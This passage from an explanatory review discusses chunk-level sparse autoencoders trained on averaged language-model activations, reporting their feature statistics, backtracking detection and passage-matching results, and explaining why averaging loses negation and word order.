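Wang and colleagues go further. They average a model's activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and train the SAE on that average, so it no longer describes single tokens. In Mean-Chunk, the SAE reconstructs the average. In Cross-Chunk, it predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the model has processed separately. A shared subject helps with this prediction, but exact wording rarely does. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines both tasks.

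Wang and colleagues repeated their count of high-level features on 1,000 random features from each SAE. In the Mean-Chunk SAE, 34.8 percent counted as high-level, compared with 17.2 percent in the token-level BatchTopK SAE. The sampling error is about three percentage points, so the improvement by this measure is too large to be due to sampling. Most Mean-Chunk features still did not count as high-level, and many of those that did may be topic features.

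Wang and colleagues tested whether features detect backtracking, where a chain of reasoning changes its plan, after the usual cue words, such as "wait", are removed. Mean-Chunk features still detected 66 percent of the cases, while the token-level features of BatchTopK and temporal SAEs detected less than 5 percent. This is strong evidence that the token-level features depended on the cue words. It is weaker evidence that the Mean-Chunk features represent backtracking, because these passages may have other things in common, such as mentions of errors and alternatives.

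Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that share few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five in 77.0 percent of cases, compared with 64.1 percent for temporal SAEs, the better of the two token-level types. One would expect this from features that represent topics.

Averaging discards the position of everything in the chunk, so the features can't show which noun is the subject, which clause "not" applies to, or where a cause ends and its effect begins. Averaging also weakens anything brief. A negation direction with a strength of 10 at one token in a chunk of 64 contributes 0.16 to the average, while a topic direction with a strength of only 2 at every token contributes 2. An SAE with a limited number of active features will tend to keep the topic.

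Another reason Cross-Chunk would miss negation and grammatical number is that they seldom help to predict the next passage. One-sentence chunks would suit these categories better, as well as relations between two clauses. Each chunk would be short enough for a single "not" to matter and would often contain both clauses of a causal or contrastive relation. Wang and colleagues used chunks of fixed lengths, so even the shortest can begin in the middle of one sentence and end in the middle of another.
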